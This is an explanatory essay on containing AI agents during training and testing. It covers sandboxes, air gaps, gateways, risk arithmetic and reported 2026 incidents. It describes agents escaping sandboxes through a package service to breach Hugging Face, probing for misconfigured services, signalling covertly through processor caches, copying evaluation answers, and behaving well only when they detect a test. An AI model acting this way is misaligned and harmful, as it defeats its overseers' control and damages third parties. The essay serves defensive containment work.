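An agent learning to book flights can learn from stored pages how to find the airline and read a table of fares, but not that the last seat may go while it compares prices, that the fare can rise between search and payment, or that a bank may refuse the card. It also can't learn about an airport that closed this morning. To teach these things offline, somebody has to write a simulated airline that takes bookings, and the simulation will include only the problems its designers thought of. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, citing TechCrunch, reports that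 OpenAI uses simulated versions of the internet alongside the cached copies.

OpenAI says that training and "most evaluation" don't need live internet access, but UNN notes that nobody yet knows how well offline training works compared with training on the open internet. This matters commercially because OpenAI makes agents such as Dots, which browse and use apps on a customer's behalf. If the offline environment leaves out something these agents need, customers may discover the problem before OpenAI does.

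A replica can also distort test results. An agent's score may be too low because nobody saved a page it needed, or too high because the replica makes the answer easier to find. For example, a test might ask for an obscure fact found on a single page. On the live web that page is one among billions, but in a replica built for the test it may be the first search result. Testers can check for the first problem by counting requests that failed because a page wasn't stored, and for the second by adding irrelevant pages to see whether scores drop.

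Tests of behaviour are harder to correct. A replica of the web shows many signs of being artificial, such as having no pages newer than a certain date. A system that detects these signs might leave other people's websites alone only because it is being tested. The opposite error is also possible. Breaking into a simulated server harms nobody, so a model trained among simulated servers might learn that breaking in is an acceptable way to finish a task. Nobody has shown how large either effect is, so good conduct in a replica is weak evidence of good conduct on the live web.

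For tests of ability, a replica has advantages that partly make up for this. Every model sees the same pages, whereas the live web changes between tests. The tester can also remove evaluation answers from the replica. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a test environment and copied evaluation answers from GitHub, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). With an offline copy of GitHub, the tester could have deleted those answers first.

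The quality of a replica also affects containment. According to ynet, the OpenAI agent that escaped in September had been trying to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a post. When its search tool didn't find the answer, it tried other search engines. Those were blocked, so it kept looking until it found a misconfigured service that let it through. This is one case, but it suggests that an operator who saves money with a poor replica gives the agent more reason to look for a way out. Even a good replica isn't enough to contain an agent, however. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack its safeguards, some of them escaped from their virtual machines.

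### The dispute over air gaps

The scientists' open letter of 13 October asks for the strictest level as a starting point. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that fears about models breaking out during tests directly prompted it, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). The letter is about "cyber-capable" models, those that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes its three recommendations:

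1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should immediately adopt high-assurance containment, and should "initially default to air gapping".
2. An international body should standardise ways of aligning and containing models that allow more outside access than an air gap does, and should keep a record of containment failures.
3. Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to that body, which should eventually make them public.

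The list of signatories grew quickly. On the first day, NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* counted more than 200, and *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) counted about twice as many. Other reports gave 453 (Главком's *Вчені закликали обмежити ШІ*) and then 463 from 34 countries (dpa-AFX), and InfoCom had 499 by 19 October. These numbers show that the worry is widespread among researchers, but they don't help an operator decide whether the benefits of an air gap outweigh its drawbacks.

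Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would mean embedding research groups in them, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world", as UNN quotes him. Researchers can now write an experiment in an office, send it to a distant data centre, watch the results come in and restart it if it fails. A full air gap would cut their connection as well as the model's, so they would have to move to the data centre or wait for somebody to carry the results out. Adler called this "a huge overhead" and said it wasn't clear to him that the security benefit would justify it for a company that did it alone.

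He co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI, and has spoken sharply about the harm that escaped models do to bystanders, so he isn't an apologist for the developers. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who has more of a stake in the matter, makes a related complaint about people who ask why the company can't just disconnect its models. The engineer wrote that training runs require many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers are constantly creating, changing and testing environments. Behind an air gap, someone would have to bring in by hand whatever each new environment needed.

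Some evidence about the cost of isolation comes from less drastic measures. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. In August it wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. An air gap is more restrictive and would presumably cost more to run. But OpenAI was rebuilding in a hurry, and an operator who plans for isolation from the start would avoid part of that expense.

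Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an air gap. NDTV takes the letter to mean that developers should physically cut models off, while dpa-AFX explains the term as physical or logical isolation. OpenAI complained in an older post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, that "airgap" is "an underspecified term", and preferred flexible isolation that lets AI systems work offline, away from untrusted networks. Adler's objection applies to physical isolation. With logical isolation, researchers keep their remote access, and network settings and software prevent the model from using it. OpenAI's offline training works roughly this way. Logical isolation costs much less than physical isolation, but it works only while the settings are right, and in September one of them was wrong. Physical separation mainly protects against that sort of mistake.

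The letter's scope is also a problem, because its first recommendation covers organisations that deploy models as well as those that test them. Taken literally, it would stop a company from offering a cyber-capable model over the internet, because the customer's connection is a network connection too. The proposal isn't an internet ban for all AI tools, as Главком says, but a literal reading would include the most capable general-purpose models, which are now cyber-capable as well.

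The recommendation is much easier to defend for tests of hacking skill. These tests can run on deliberately vulnerable practice machines, so they don't need the internet, and a small team can travel to the hardware for a few weeks. They also carry the greatest danger. OpenAI says the models that reached Hugging Face were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. For routine research and training, which thousands of people change daily, Adler's objection is strong, and a replica with well-tested logical isolation is more realistic.

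### Expected loss

To decide whether live access is worth the risk, an operator can begin by comparing two amounts. Let $N$ be the number of runs, $p$ the probability that a run ends in a breach of somebody else's systems, $L$ the average loss per breach and $V$ the extra value of live access over the next best level, such as a replica. Live access is worth having, on this reckoning, if

$$V > N \times p \times L.$$

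In an invented example, an operator plans 10,000 runs, which would be worth $400,000 more in total with live access than on a replica. Each run with live access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a breach, and a breach costs $5 million. The operator should expect 0.1 breaches, for an expected loss of $500,000. That exceeds the $400,000 gain, so the runs should stay on the replica. If the chance of a breach is 1 in 1,000,000 per run, the expected loss falls to $50,000, and live access has an expected net gain of $350,000. The two options break even at 1 in 125,000.

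So the operator has to know whether the probability is above or below 1 in 125,000, and past runs give little evidence about something so rare. If the probability of a breach in each run is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ and falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. Ten thousand runs without a breach therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 1 in 3,300. The operator would need about 375,000 runs without a breach to show that the probability is below 1 in 125,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in 1,000,000.

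Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had breached real companies, InfoCom reports. Applying that rate, about 1 in 47,000, to the invented example would give an expected loss of roughly $1.06 million, well above the value of access. But three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000, and the expected loss from about $220,000 to $3.1 million, so the operator couldn't be sure which choice was better.

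The true uncertainty is larger than that. All three breaches needed the internet connection that a testing partner had left open by mistake. If most of the other runs had no such connection, the breach rate among connected runs is higher than 1 in 47,000, and that is the rate an operator needs when considering live access. Some breaches may also be missing from the count. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic found its cases, which went back as far as April, only when it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure, and that OpenAI's models were loose for several days before anyone there realised.

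A breach rate measured on one model may not apply to the next, as OpenAI learned from its more persistent long-running model. Runs also aren't independent when agents share infrastructure, because a way out that one agent finds may be open to all of them. The average number of breaches could be the same as with independent runs, but they would tend to happen all at once.

Even if the operator knew the probability, the comparison would treat two very different risks as equal. A breach that costs $5 million and has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per run gives an expected loss of $500,000 over 10,000 runs, and so does a breach that costs $5 billion and has a probability of 1 in 100 million. An insurer or a large company can absorb the first and make up for it over many projects. The second might bankrupt the company that caused it, leaving no later projects over which to average the loss. Some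 losses also have no price. If an agent publishes people's medical records or helps to cause a death, the operator can enter a figure for $L$, but paying it doesn't restore what was lost.

Expected loss also doesn't account for the fact that an operator can open access later but can't always reverse the results of opening it too soon. Waiting can be the better choice even in money terms. Suppose the operator in the example thinks the two probabilities are equally likely, and make the generous assumption that a month of further work would reveal which is right. Opening now has an average expected loss of $275,000 and so gains $125,000. Waiting gains $350,000 if the lower probability is right and nothing otherwise, for an average of $175,000. The operator should therefore wait unless the month's delay costs more than $50,000. The possibility of permanent harm strengthens the case for waiting,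 because the calculation includes that harm only at the price the operator assigned to it.

A better procedure is to first identify the worst thing the system could do, and remove its access to anything whose loss money couldn't compensate for, however unlikely that loss seems. The operator then compares the value of the remaining access with its expected loss. The first step doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability of one in a million, but it works only if the restriction holds.

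### Who gains and who pays

The calculations so far include everyone's losses, but a developer deciding alone may consider only its own. Suppose the developer in the invented example expects to pay a fifth of the damage from any breach, through compensation, repairs and lost business. If the chance of a breach is 1 in 100,000, its expected loss is $100,000, so it opens access and gains $300,000 on average. Outsiders lose $400,000 on average, leaving everyone combined $100,000 worse off. The developer would keep access closed only if it expected to pay more than 80% of the damage.

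Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* compares this with a car maker that lets its staff drive experimental trucks in a closed arena, where they can hurt only themselves. Adler told the newsletter that the AI incidents are more like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people "who weren't even passengers". Those people didn't agree to the risk, get no share of the $400,000, and may not know whom to ask for compensation. Two of the companies that Claude breached learned of the breach from Anthropic, according to InfoCom.

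Liability is the usual remedy, because it makes the developer pay for harm to others. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, thinks it is already powerful, saying developers would face "incredible" civil and criminal liabilities if their models caused damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. But NDTV notes that no US federal law specifically governs these models, so an injured company would have to rely on more general law and prove what happened from logs that the developer holds. Tom's Hardware also says that a safety bill Anthropic has proposed would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damages were at stake. That dollar threshold is 200 times the loss per breach in the invented example. Liability is also weakest against the largest harms, because a court cannot collect more than the developer owns.

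Developers do bear some of the consequences themselves. OpenAI has halted training, delayed research and rebuilt its testing environments because of harm or possible harm to outsiders. It might have done less if the Hugging Face intrusion had stayed secret. The letter's third recommendation therefore does more than help researchers learn from mistakes, because a developer that has to report every containment failure can expect to bear more of the consequences and so has more reason to prevent failures.

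Competition discourages companies from isolating their systems. Adler objected to the burden an air gap places on a company that adopts one "unilaterally". Such a company bears the whole burden, while most of the benefit goes to others and its rivals change nothing. A common standard would remove that disadvantage, at least among the companies that had to follow it. Tom's Hardware, summarising a report by Axios, says that multiple employees of frontier AI companies worry that their executives will choose profit over safety. Restraint is still possible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some live access in October without any common rule, but competition could lead either company to reverse that decision when a rival gets ahead.

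An operator can correct part of the problem without waiting for a law by counting outsiders' losses in full, whoever pays for them. It also helps if someone outside the team that wants live access estimates the probability of a breach. In the invented example, that team could get its way just by writing 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and nobody would have enough clean runs to prove the estimate wrong.

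## Building the boundary

Construction starts with a list of what the task needs. The operator puts everything else out of reach, so a mistake in the list usually produces an error message instead of a breach. For the coding agent, the list might read:

- the faulty program's files, to read and change
- the tests, to run but not to change
- a dozen named packages
- a temporary folder
- 4 gigabytes of memory, two processor cores and one hour
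- a place to leave the finished repair

The operator's own needs are easier to forget. These include collecting the agent's logs, measuring its memory use and checking the identity of whatever connects to the company's services. Each of these tasks usually requires a connection out of the sandbox, and that connection belongs on the list too.

The access an agent needs also changes during a job. The coding agent has to contact the package server while it installs packages, but not while it runs the tests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for AI agents that can withdraw network access when the test program starts. An operator who writes a single list for the whole job leaves the network open while newly downloaded and newly written code is running, which is when an open network is most dangerous.

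### Choosing the compute isolation

To open a file or send network traffic, a program must make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the whole machine. The main kinds of isolation differ in how much of the host machine the agent's code can still access, and a flaw in any shared part could let the agent escape.

| Isolation | How it works | What it still shares with the host |
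|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions, such as Sandlock | The kernel refuses some of the program's requests | The kernel, and everything the rules leave open |
| Container, such as Docker | The kernel gives the program its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | An ordinary program handles most requests in the kernel's place | The kernel, though the agent's code can reach much less of it, and the processor |
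| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | A small virtual machine runs a kernel of its own | The software that runs the virtual machines, and the processor |
| Separate hardware | The agent has a computer to itself | Any network that connects the machines, and the tools staff use to manage them |

Process restrictions and containers both fail if the agent can exploit the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that their design trusts the kernel, and they recommend a microVM when hostile code from several customers runs on one machine. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a blog post by a specialist in Linux containers, says "Containers don't contain". That is too strong as a general rule, because a container still stops any program that has no kernel flaw to exploit. But the post is about agents that are already good at finding and combining flaws, and an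 operator who runs such agents should assume that they may get past the kernel.

A microVM prevents an agent from directly attacking the host's kernel, but it still shares a processor with other virtual machines. According to Engadget, OpenAI's test agents communicated between virtual machines through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. Separate hardware closes that route, but it requires buying and maintaining a computer for each agent that must not communicate with the others.

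A practical advantage of weaker isolation is faster startup. Wang and Zheng timed a command that only prints a line of text, on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 gigabytes of memory and Linux 6.18. Over 20 runs, Sandlock added a median of about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Docker took roughly 44 times as long, or about a quarter of a second. In another test, the Redis database handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 with no isolation. Under Docker, it reached about 76% of the unisolated speed.

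These figures come from Sandlock's own developers, who call their evaluation preliminary. They compared Sandlock only with Docker and with no isolation. Their paper also lists start-up times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but they did not measure these in the same test.

Start-up time is a poor reason to run a capable agent directly on the host's kernel when the job lasts an hour. Starting 500 short commands separately would take about 3 seconds in total under Sandlock and more than 2 minutes under Docker, but the operator doesn't have to start a new container or virtual machine for every command. One microVM can hold the entire job and adds perhaps a tenth of a second, and process restrictions inside it can apply different rules to each command.

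### Files, credentials and computing power

The agent should see only the files on the list. This matters most on a developer's own computer, where the home folder may hold keys for logging in to other machines. Sandlock refuses access to any folder the operator hasn't granted. Wang and Zheng tested it on ten simple cases, such as reading a file outside the granted folders or connecting to an unlisted host, and it correctly allowed or refused each one. These tests show that the rules work as written, but they are weak evidence that the sandbox would stop an attacker who spends days looking for a way around them.

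Sandlock can also write the agent's changes to a separate layer. When the job ends, the operator can merge them into the real files, discard them or keep them for inspection. This lets a reviewer read the coding agent's repair before it affects the program.

File checks, like a gateway, belong outside the agent's control. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare an AI agent to a computer with an untrusted user. The language model is the user, and the software that carries out its requests should act like a kernel, with powers the user lacks. They examined four assistants of the OpenClaw type, open-source agents that people install on their own machines and connect to their email, files and accounts. In all four, the software checked file access with the same privileges it used to process incoming messages, so anyone who took control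 of the message processing could also get past the file checks.

Credentials, meaning passwords, keys and access tokens, need more care than ordinary files because they extend the agent's reach to other machines. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends credentials that are narrow in scope and expire quickly. For example, if the coding agent's token can write to one repository for one hour, an outsider who obtains it can tamper with only that repository until the hour is up. A leaked administrator password that never expired would expose every repository until somebody noticed. It is safer still to keep the credential out of the sandbox and have an outside service add it to permitted requests. The agent can still misuse whatever those requests allow, but it can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere.

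Limits on memory, processor time and the number of running processes stop one agent from taking resources the others need, and they keep test scores comparable. Sandlock enforces its memory limit by counting the memory a program requests. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for buggy code, but they say cgroups, a Linux kernel feature that meters groups of programs, work better against a program that is trying to exhaust the machine's resources. Services that agents share need limits too. On 4 July 2026, heavy use by OpenAI's agents made the company's internal package service unavailable, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

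### Networks, disposal and separation

The safest way to set up network access is to start with no connections and then add the few on the list. Sandlock looks up the address of each permitted host once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps that address until the end, so nobody can redirect the name to a different machine partway through. It doesn't accept patterns such as "any address ending in example.com". It also fails closed, meaning that it refuses any request it can't check reliably. In Wang and Zheng's test, checking each message by host raised the time for a small message and its reply from 20 to 55 microseconds, a negligible increase for an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for every answer from a language model.

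The operator should also create a new sandbox for each job and delete it afterwards. This removes programs the agent left running, settings it changed and credentials it saved, and it gives every test the same starting point. But deletion only clears what was inside the sandbox, so a file the agent stored on a shared server will still be there for the next run.

Shared servers are also the weak point in keeping agents apart. OpenAI intended most of its agents to work in isolation, each in its own virtual computer, but some of these agents exchanged information through the package service. An operator can give each agent its own copy of such a service, or let agents read from the shared one without writing to it. Read-only access still leaves covert channels, such as Lampson's example of a program that signals by changing the load on the machine, but they carry far less information than a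 folder both agents can write to.

Separation can also protect data within a single job. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads material from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside. Anyone who hijacks such an agent can make it send the data out. Wang and Zheng address this by splitting the job into stages with different permissions. A stage that reads web pages gets no network access of its own, and a stage that can send traffic gets no private files. The stages pass their results along a one-way pipe. A hijacked stage can still put misleading text into the pipe, so the later stage's designer should treat its input as untrusted.

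### Indirect reach

A sandbox with no internet connection may still be able to reach the internet through something else. The coding agent needs packages, and its operator needs logs, so the operator permits two connections. The package service in turn needs the internet to fetch new packages. The log collector uses it to send alerts to staff. In this graph, an arrow means "can open a connection to":

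```
             +--> package service --+
sandbox -----+                      +--> internet
             +--> log collector ----+
```

An agent that takes control of the package service or the log collector can use every connection that service has. It could therefore reach the internet by compromising one service, even though the sandbox has no direct connection to the internet and a check of its own settings would find nothing wrong. An operator can measure how well the internet is protected by counting the services an agent would have to compromise on the easiest route.

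Credentials can shorten a route. If the package service stores an administrator's password for a second service, an agent that takes over the first has probably taken over both, and the operator should count the two services as one.

The graph should include programs that only read what the agent produces, such as those that display its logs or grade its answers. These programs process text the agent wrote, so a flaw in one could give the agent control of it. They may run on well-connected machines outside the sandbox, where nobody thinks of them as part of the boundary.

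### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an agent's indirect access led to an actual breach. OpenAI was testing, with reduced safeguards, how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The most active was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's products. The sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted. That service had internet access for the limited purpose of downloading packages.

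The agents got out through the package service and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained some private data. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but its isolation depended on the false assumption that the package service would only ever fetch packages. A stronger virtual machine would not have blocked this route, because the agents were allowed to contact the service. The Cloud Security Alliance traces the whole escalation to a single piece of shared infrastructure "with broader access than it needed".

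OpenAI had already tried to repair the service. An agent first used it to get online on 26 May, and a team at the company noticed some disallowed access late that month. When the service broke down in July, the people handling the outage did not yet understand what that access implied. They rebuilt the service, tightened its access controls and revoked the agents' credentials. The repair removed particular flaws, but the sandbox could still contact the service and the service could still contact the internet, so another flaw let the agents get online again by 8 July. OpenAI identified its agents' connection to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July.

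### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets new rules for the company's research environments. The central rule, on indirect reach, is that compromising a single workload (such as a training or test job) or a single supporting service must not be enough to give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. The count in the graph above must therefore be at least two.

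OpenAI also requires a more strongly isolated sandbox for code that a model wrote and for any software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, including log viewers and graders, which a designer might overlook. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody is using them. It applied the strictest safeguards to all cybersecurity work and to Astra, a model it had not yet released and thought might have critical hacking ability. It gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to the new environments.

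The coding agent's operator could satisfy the central rule like this:

```
sandbox --> package store --> fetcher --> internet
sandbox --> log collector
```

The store only keeps packages. The fetcher, a separate program on another machine, downloads the ones that staff have listed. The log collector no longer has a connection to the internet, and staff read the logs from inside the company's network. An agent that takes over the store now has to take over the fetcher as well to reach the internet. To check the design, the operator can assume that an agent controls one service, see whether the agent could then reach the internet, and repeat this for each of the others. With 20 services, this takes 20 checks. Operators who want the boundary to hold even if two services are compromised need to check every pair, which takes 190 checks.

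OpenAI's environment did not necessarily comply with the rule when the company published it. OpenAI wrote in August that it had started to put the requirements into effect. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July OpenAI cut the number of connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, and that its own test agents later found flaws in almost all of those services. Each of those services could have played the role of the log collector in the first graph. The agent that escaped in September got out through a misconfigured service.

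In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* went further by combining the offline replica with several layers of isolation. It also explains that research environments need stronger boundaries than products do because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three layers for research. A sandbox restricts what the agent's code may do, a virtual machine surrounds the sandbox, and a perimeter cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. The perimeter does the most to limit indirect reach, because an agent that takes over the package service, or even the machine hosting the virtual machines, is still inside it. In addition to sandboxing, OpenAI uses alignment testing and close monitoring when its own staff use a model.

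These rules are a clear improvement on the deny-by-default networking OpenAI used before the incident. OpenAI's older post, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes blocking outgoing traffic except to a short allowlist and using gVisor for some higher-risk tasks. The main aim was to keep unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from getting out. An allowlist that permits a well-connected package service complies with that older policy but violates the August 2026 rule.

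### When layers fail together

Requiring two compromises helps only if the second is difficult for an agent that has managed the first. Suppose that a virtual machine and a gateway each fail in 1% of runs, and that an agent gets out only if both fail. The chance of that is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{VM fails}) \times P(\text{gateway fails} \mid \text{VM fails}).$$

If each barrier fails in 1% of runs and the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.01% of runs. If one flaw or one stolen password defeats both, they fail together in 1% of runs, and the gateway adds no protection beyond the other barrier.

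Most real designs fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that one in ten of each barrier's failures has a cause that defeats both, such as an administrator's password that works on either, and that the rest are independent:

| Causes of failure | Chance that both fail | Expected escapes in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.01% | 1 |
| One in ten shared | About 0.11% | About 11 |
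| All shared | 1% | 100 |

A small overlap makes escapes about eleven times as common as they would be if the barriers failed independently. Adding a third barrier with the same weakness hardly helps, because the shared password alone still lets the agent out in 0.1% of runs. With three independent barriers, the chance of escape would be 0.0001%. An operator gains much more by changing the password on one barrier than by building another.

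The shared causes of barrier failures are often ordinary. Two barriers may use the same software library or run on the same host, or one person may have configured both and made the same mistake twice. In the design with a package store and a fetcher, the obvious error would be to run the same package software on both machines, because a single flaw would then open the whole route. Babcock and colleagues advise combining dissimilar mechanisms to address this problem.

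Even barriers that have nothing in common face the same attacker. An agent skilled enough to get through the virtual machine is more likely than most to get through the gateway, so the two barriers won't fail independently. The July agents combined several previously unknown flaws. Separate runs aren't independent either when agents share infrastructure. The 0.01% figure is therefore a best case, and using it for a real system requires evidence that the barriers fail independently.

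### Grading a sandbox

A good way to judge a sandbox's strength is to take each path from the agent to something it must not reach and grade it by what would have to go wrong before the agent could use it. This is more useful than relying on product names, because a microVM with a carelessly written allowlist may protect the internet less well than a container with no network access.

| Grade | What stops the agent | What would have to go wrong | Example for the coding agent |
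|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A written rule | The model ignores or forgets the rule | The prompt forbids contacting other sites |
| Check within the agent's control | Software that runs with the agent's own privileges | The agent alters or avoids the check | The allowlist runs inside the sandbox |
| Outside enforcement | Software that the agent can't alter | One component has a flaw or a wrong setting | A gateway applies the allowlist |
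| Independent layers | Two or more dissimilar barriers | Each fails, or they turn out to share a weakness | The package store and the fetcher run different software on separate machines |
| No path | Nothing connects the two | Somebody adds a connection, or the agent finds a covert channel | The packages arrive on a disk and the machine has no network |

Instructions are the weakest form of containment because nothing enforces them. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw-type assistants keep their security guidance in text files that the model reads along with all its other input. The model may follow this guidance, but text it reads later can override it.

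Instructions can still be worth having. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during hacking exercises. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, though the result doesn't separate the effects of the two. A reduction that large may still leave too many attempts. If an agent would otherwise attack the infrastructure in 1% of runs, a hundredfold reduction leaves about one attack in 10,000 runs, so the operator still needs a stronger safeguard to stop the remaining attacks.

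A sandbox's overall grade is the grade of its least protected path to the harm in question. This applies the weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues to barriers instead of evidence. Suppose the coding agent runs in a microVM behind a gateway, with two independent layers between it and the internet. If it can also read the payroll password and connect to the payroll database, only an instruction protects the payroll. The sandbox may be good enough for isolating the agent from the internet but useless for protecting the payroll, so the operator has to name the harm before grading it.

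The grades indicate what to check when a new model arrives, not how likely a barrier is to fail. A small gateway that experts have examined for years may let less through than an air gap whose staff plug in disks of unknown origin. A barrier that consists of instructions depends on how the model behaves, so the operator has to test it again with every model. A barrier enforced by software depends on how good the model is at finding flaws. Where there is no path, the operator mainly has to check whether somebody has connected one since the last inspection.

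## Securing the channels that stay open

Even a well-built boundary has channels that stay open so that the agent can do its work. The coding agent uses more of them than its two permitted destinations suggest:

| Channel | What it is for | What else it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | Fetching a page or calling a service | Anything the agent writes into the address or uploads |
| Name lookups | Turning a name such as packages.example into a numerical address | Data in the name itself, which may reach whoever runs that domain |
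| Package downloads | Getting ready-made components | Outward, a message in the choice of package; inward, hostile code or instructions |
| Logs and metrics | Showing staff what the agent did | Text that the agent wrote, delivered to a well-connected machine |
| Messages to other agents | Dividing up work | Secrets, or instructions that the operator never gave |
| Files handed to people | Delivering the repair | Code that runs when somebody opens or installs the file |
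| Conversation | Explaining the repair, asking for access | Persuasion |

Name lookups are easy to miss because programs make them automatically before most web requests. If the sandbox looks up a name before the gateway refuses the request, the name has already been sent outside. So the gateway should do the lookups itself, and only for names on the allowlist.

Just viewing a file or log can be dangerous. *The AGI Containment Problem* lists past flaws that let displayed text run commands on the reader's computer. In its *Sandbox security* guide, Cloudflare, which rents out sandboxes, warns of a similar risk from web pages that an agent has built. Such a page runs in the visitor's browser, where it can use the visitor's login to an application at the same address. Cloudflare recommends serving these pages from a domain that the application doesn't use.

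Babcock and colleagues add that an alarm system may have to censor the details of what it detects. They don't explain why, but an alert that quotes the agent delivers the agent's words to a person who is already worried and may act in a hurry.

The inventory can't include channels that nobody knows about, such as the one OpenAI's test agents found in the processor's cache.

### What a secured channel needs

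A channel is secured when the operator knows what it is for, can see what passes through it and can stop it. That requires:

- a verified identity at the other end, so that an impostor can't pose as the package registry and supply hostile code
- a stated purpose, without which nobody can tell use from misuse
- integrity, so that nobody can change a message on the way without the recipient noticing
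- confidentiality from third parties, since a proposed repair may reveal a flaw that the company hasn't yet fixed
- inspection by the operator, who has to be able to read what third parties can't
- limited capacity, which bounds the loss when inspection misses something
- records that the agent can't alter or delete
- a means of revocation, so that the operator can withdraw access in the middle of a job

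The channel must also fail closed. If the program that inspects traffic crashes, the gateway should refuse everything until it is running again. It should do the same when the log is full, or an agent could get unrecorded access by filling the log with junk.

If a channel closes whenever its inspection program fails, an ordinary fault can stop a harmless job, and staff who lose a day's work will want to switch the check off. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers might ignore or disable safeguards that seem to raise false alarms. A second copy of the inspection program costs more than a bypass switch, but it keeps the work going without letting data through uninspected.

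The stated purpose also needs an owner. Carlucci and colleagues write that each enforcement mechanism is "only as tight as its policy content". In the public record of how AI developers work, they found that code reviewers assess individual changes but not their combined effect. An allowlist can have the same problem, since twenty additions may each be reasonable when made but together let an agent move a file almost anywhere. Giving every entry an owner and an expiry date helps, as long as somebody also rereads the whole list periodically.

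### Why encryption isn't enough

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption for web traffic, meets three of the requirements for a secure connection. The server presents a certificate showing that it controls the name the agent asked for. The two ends then agree on keys that hide their messages from anyone in between and reveal any alteration.

But a valid certificate doesn't show that the recipient should have the data. Someone who sets up a server to collect stolen data can get a certificate for it in minutes, free of charge, and TLS will then ensure that only that server can read what is sent. TLS also doesn't check whether the content is allowed to leave, so a payroll database can be sent over an encrypted connection like any other data.

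Encryption can also prevent the operator from inspecting what the agent sends. If only the agent and the destination hold the keys, the gateway can't read the content, although it can usually detect which server the agent contacts, when, and how much data passes. It would let the agent upload to the results repository without detecting that the upload contained the payroll.

The usual solution is for the agent to send its encrypted request to the gateway, which decrypts and checks it, then sends it to the destination over a second encrypted connection. Third parties still can't read the request. The sandbox has to accept the gateway's certificate in place of the destination's. This means the agent can't check the destination's certificate, so the gateway must. The gateway also handles every file and password in readable form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

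Some programs accept only the certificate they expect and stop working behind such a gateway. The operator then has to choose between doing without the program and leaving open a channel that nobody can inspect. An agent can also encrypt a file before sending it. After removing the outer encryption, the gateway finds data that looks random, and no test reliably distinguishes that from a file in an unfamiliar compressed format. Under the fail-closed rule, the gateway refuses any content it can't fully read.

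### Gateways and credentials

The coding agent's gateway could work with rules as short as these:

```
read    packages.example   the twelve listed packages, fixed versions
write   results.example    one repair, at most 50 kilobytes
refuse and record everything else
```

Under these rules, the agent can submit a repair but cannot read other people's projects. If the package server redirects the agent to another address, the gateway treats the redirect as a new request and checks it against the same rules.

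None of this affects traffic that bypasses the gateway. Cloudflare gives an example from its own product. A container (one of its sandboxes) starts with no internet access, and a program outside it, the outbound handler, processes the requests it intercepts. If the operator also turns on general internet access, every connection the handler doesn't cover goes straight out. The customer may believe that the handler controls everything, because the requests it does control behave as expected.

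The same guide shows how a credential can end up inside a sandbox by accident. An operator gives an agent access to a private repository by including a token in the repository's address. Git saves that address, token included, in a settings file. The tests, and every package they load, can read the file and send the token anywhere the sandbox can reach. A snapshot of the sandbox also saves the token, so it comes back whenever somebody restores the snapshot.

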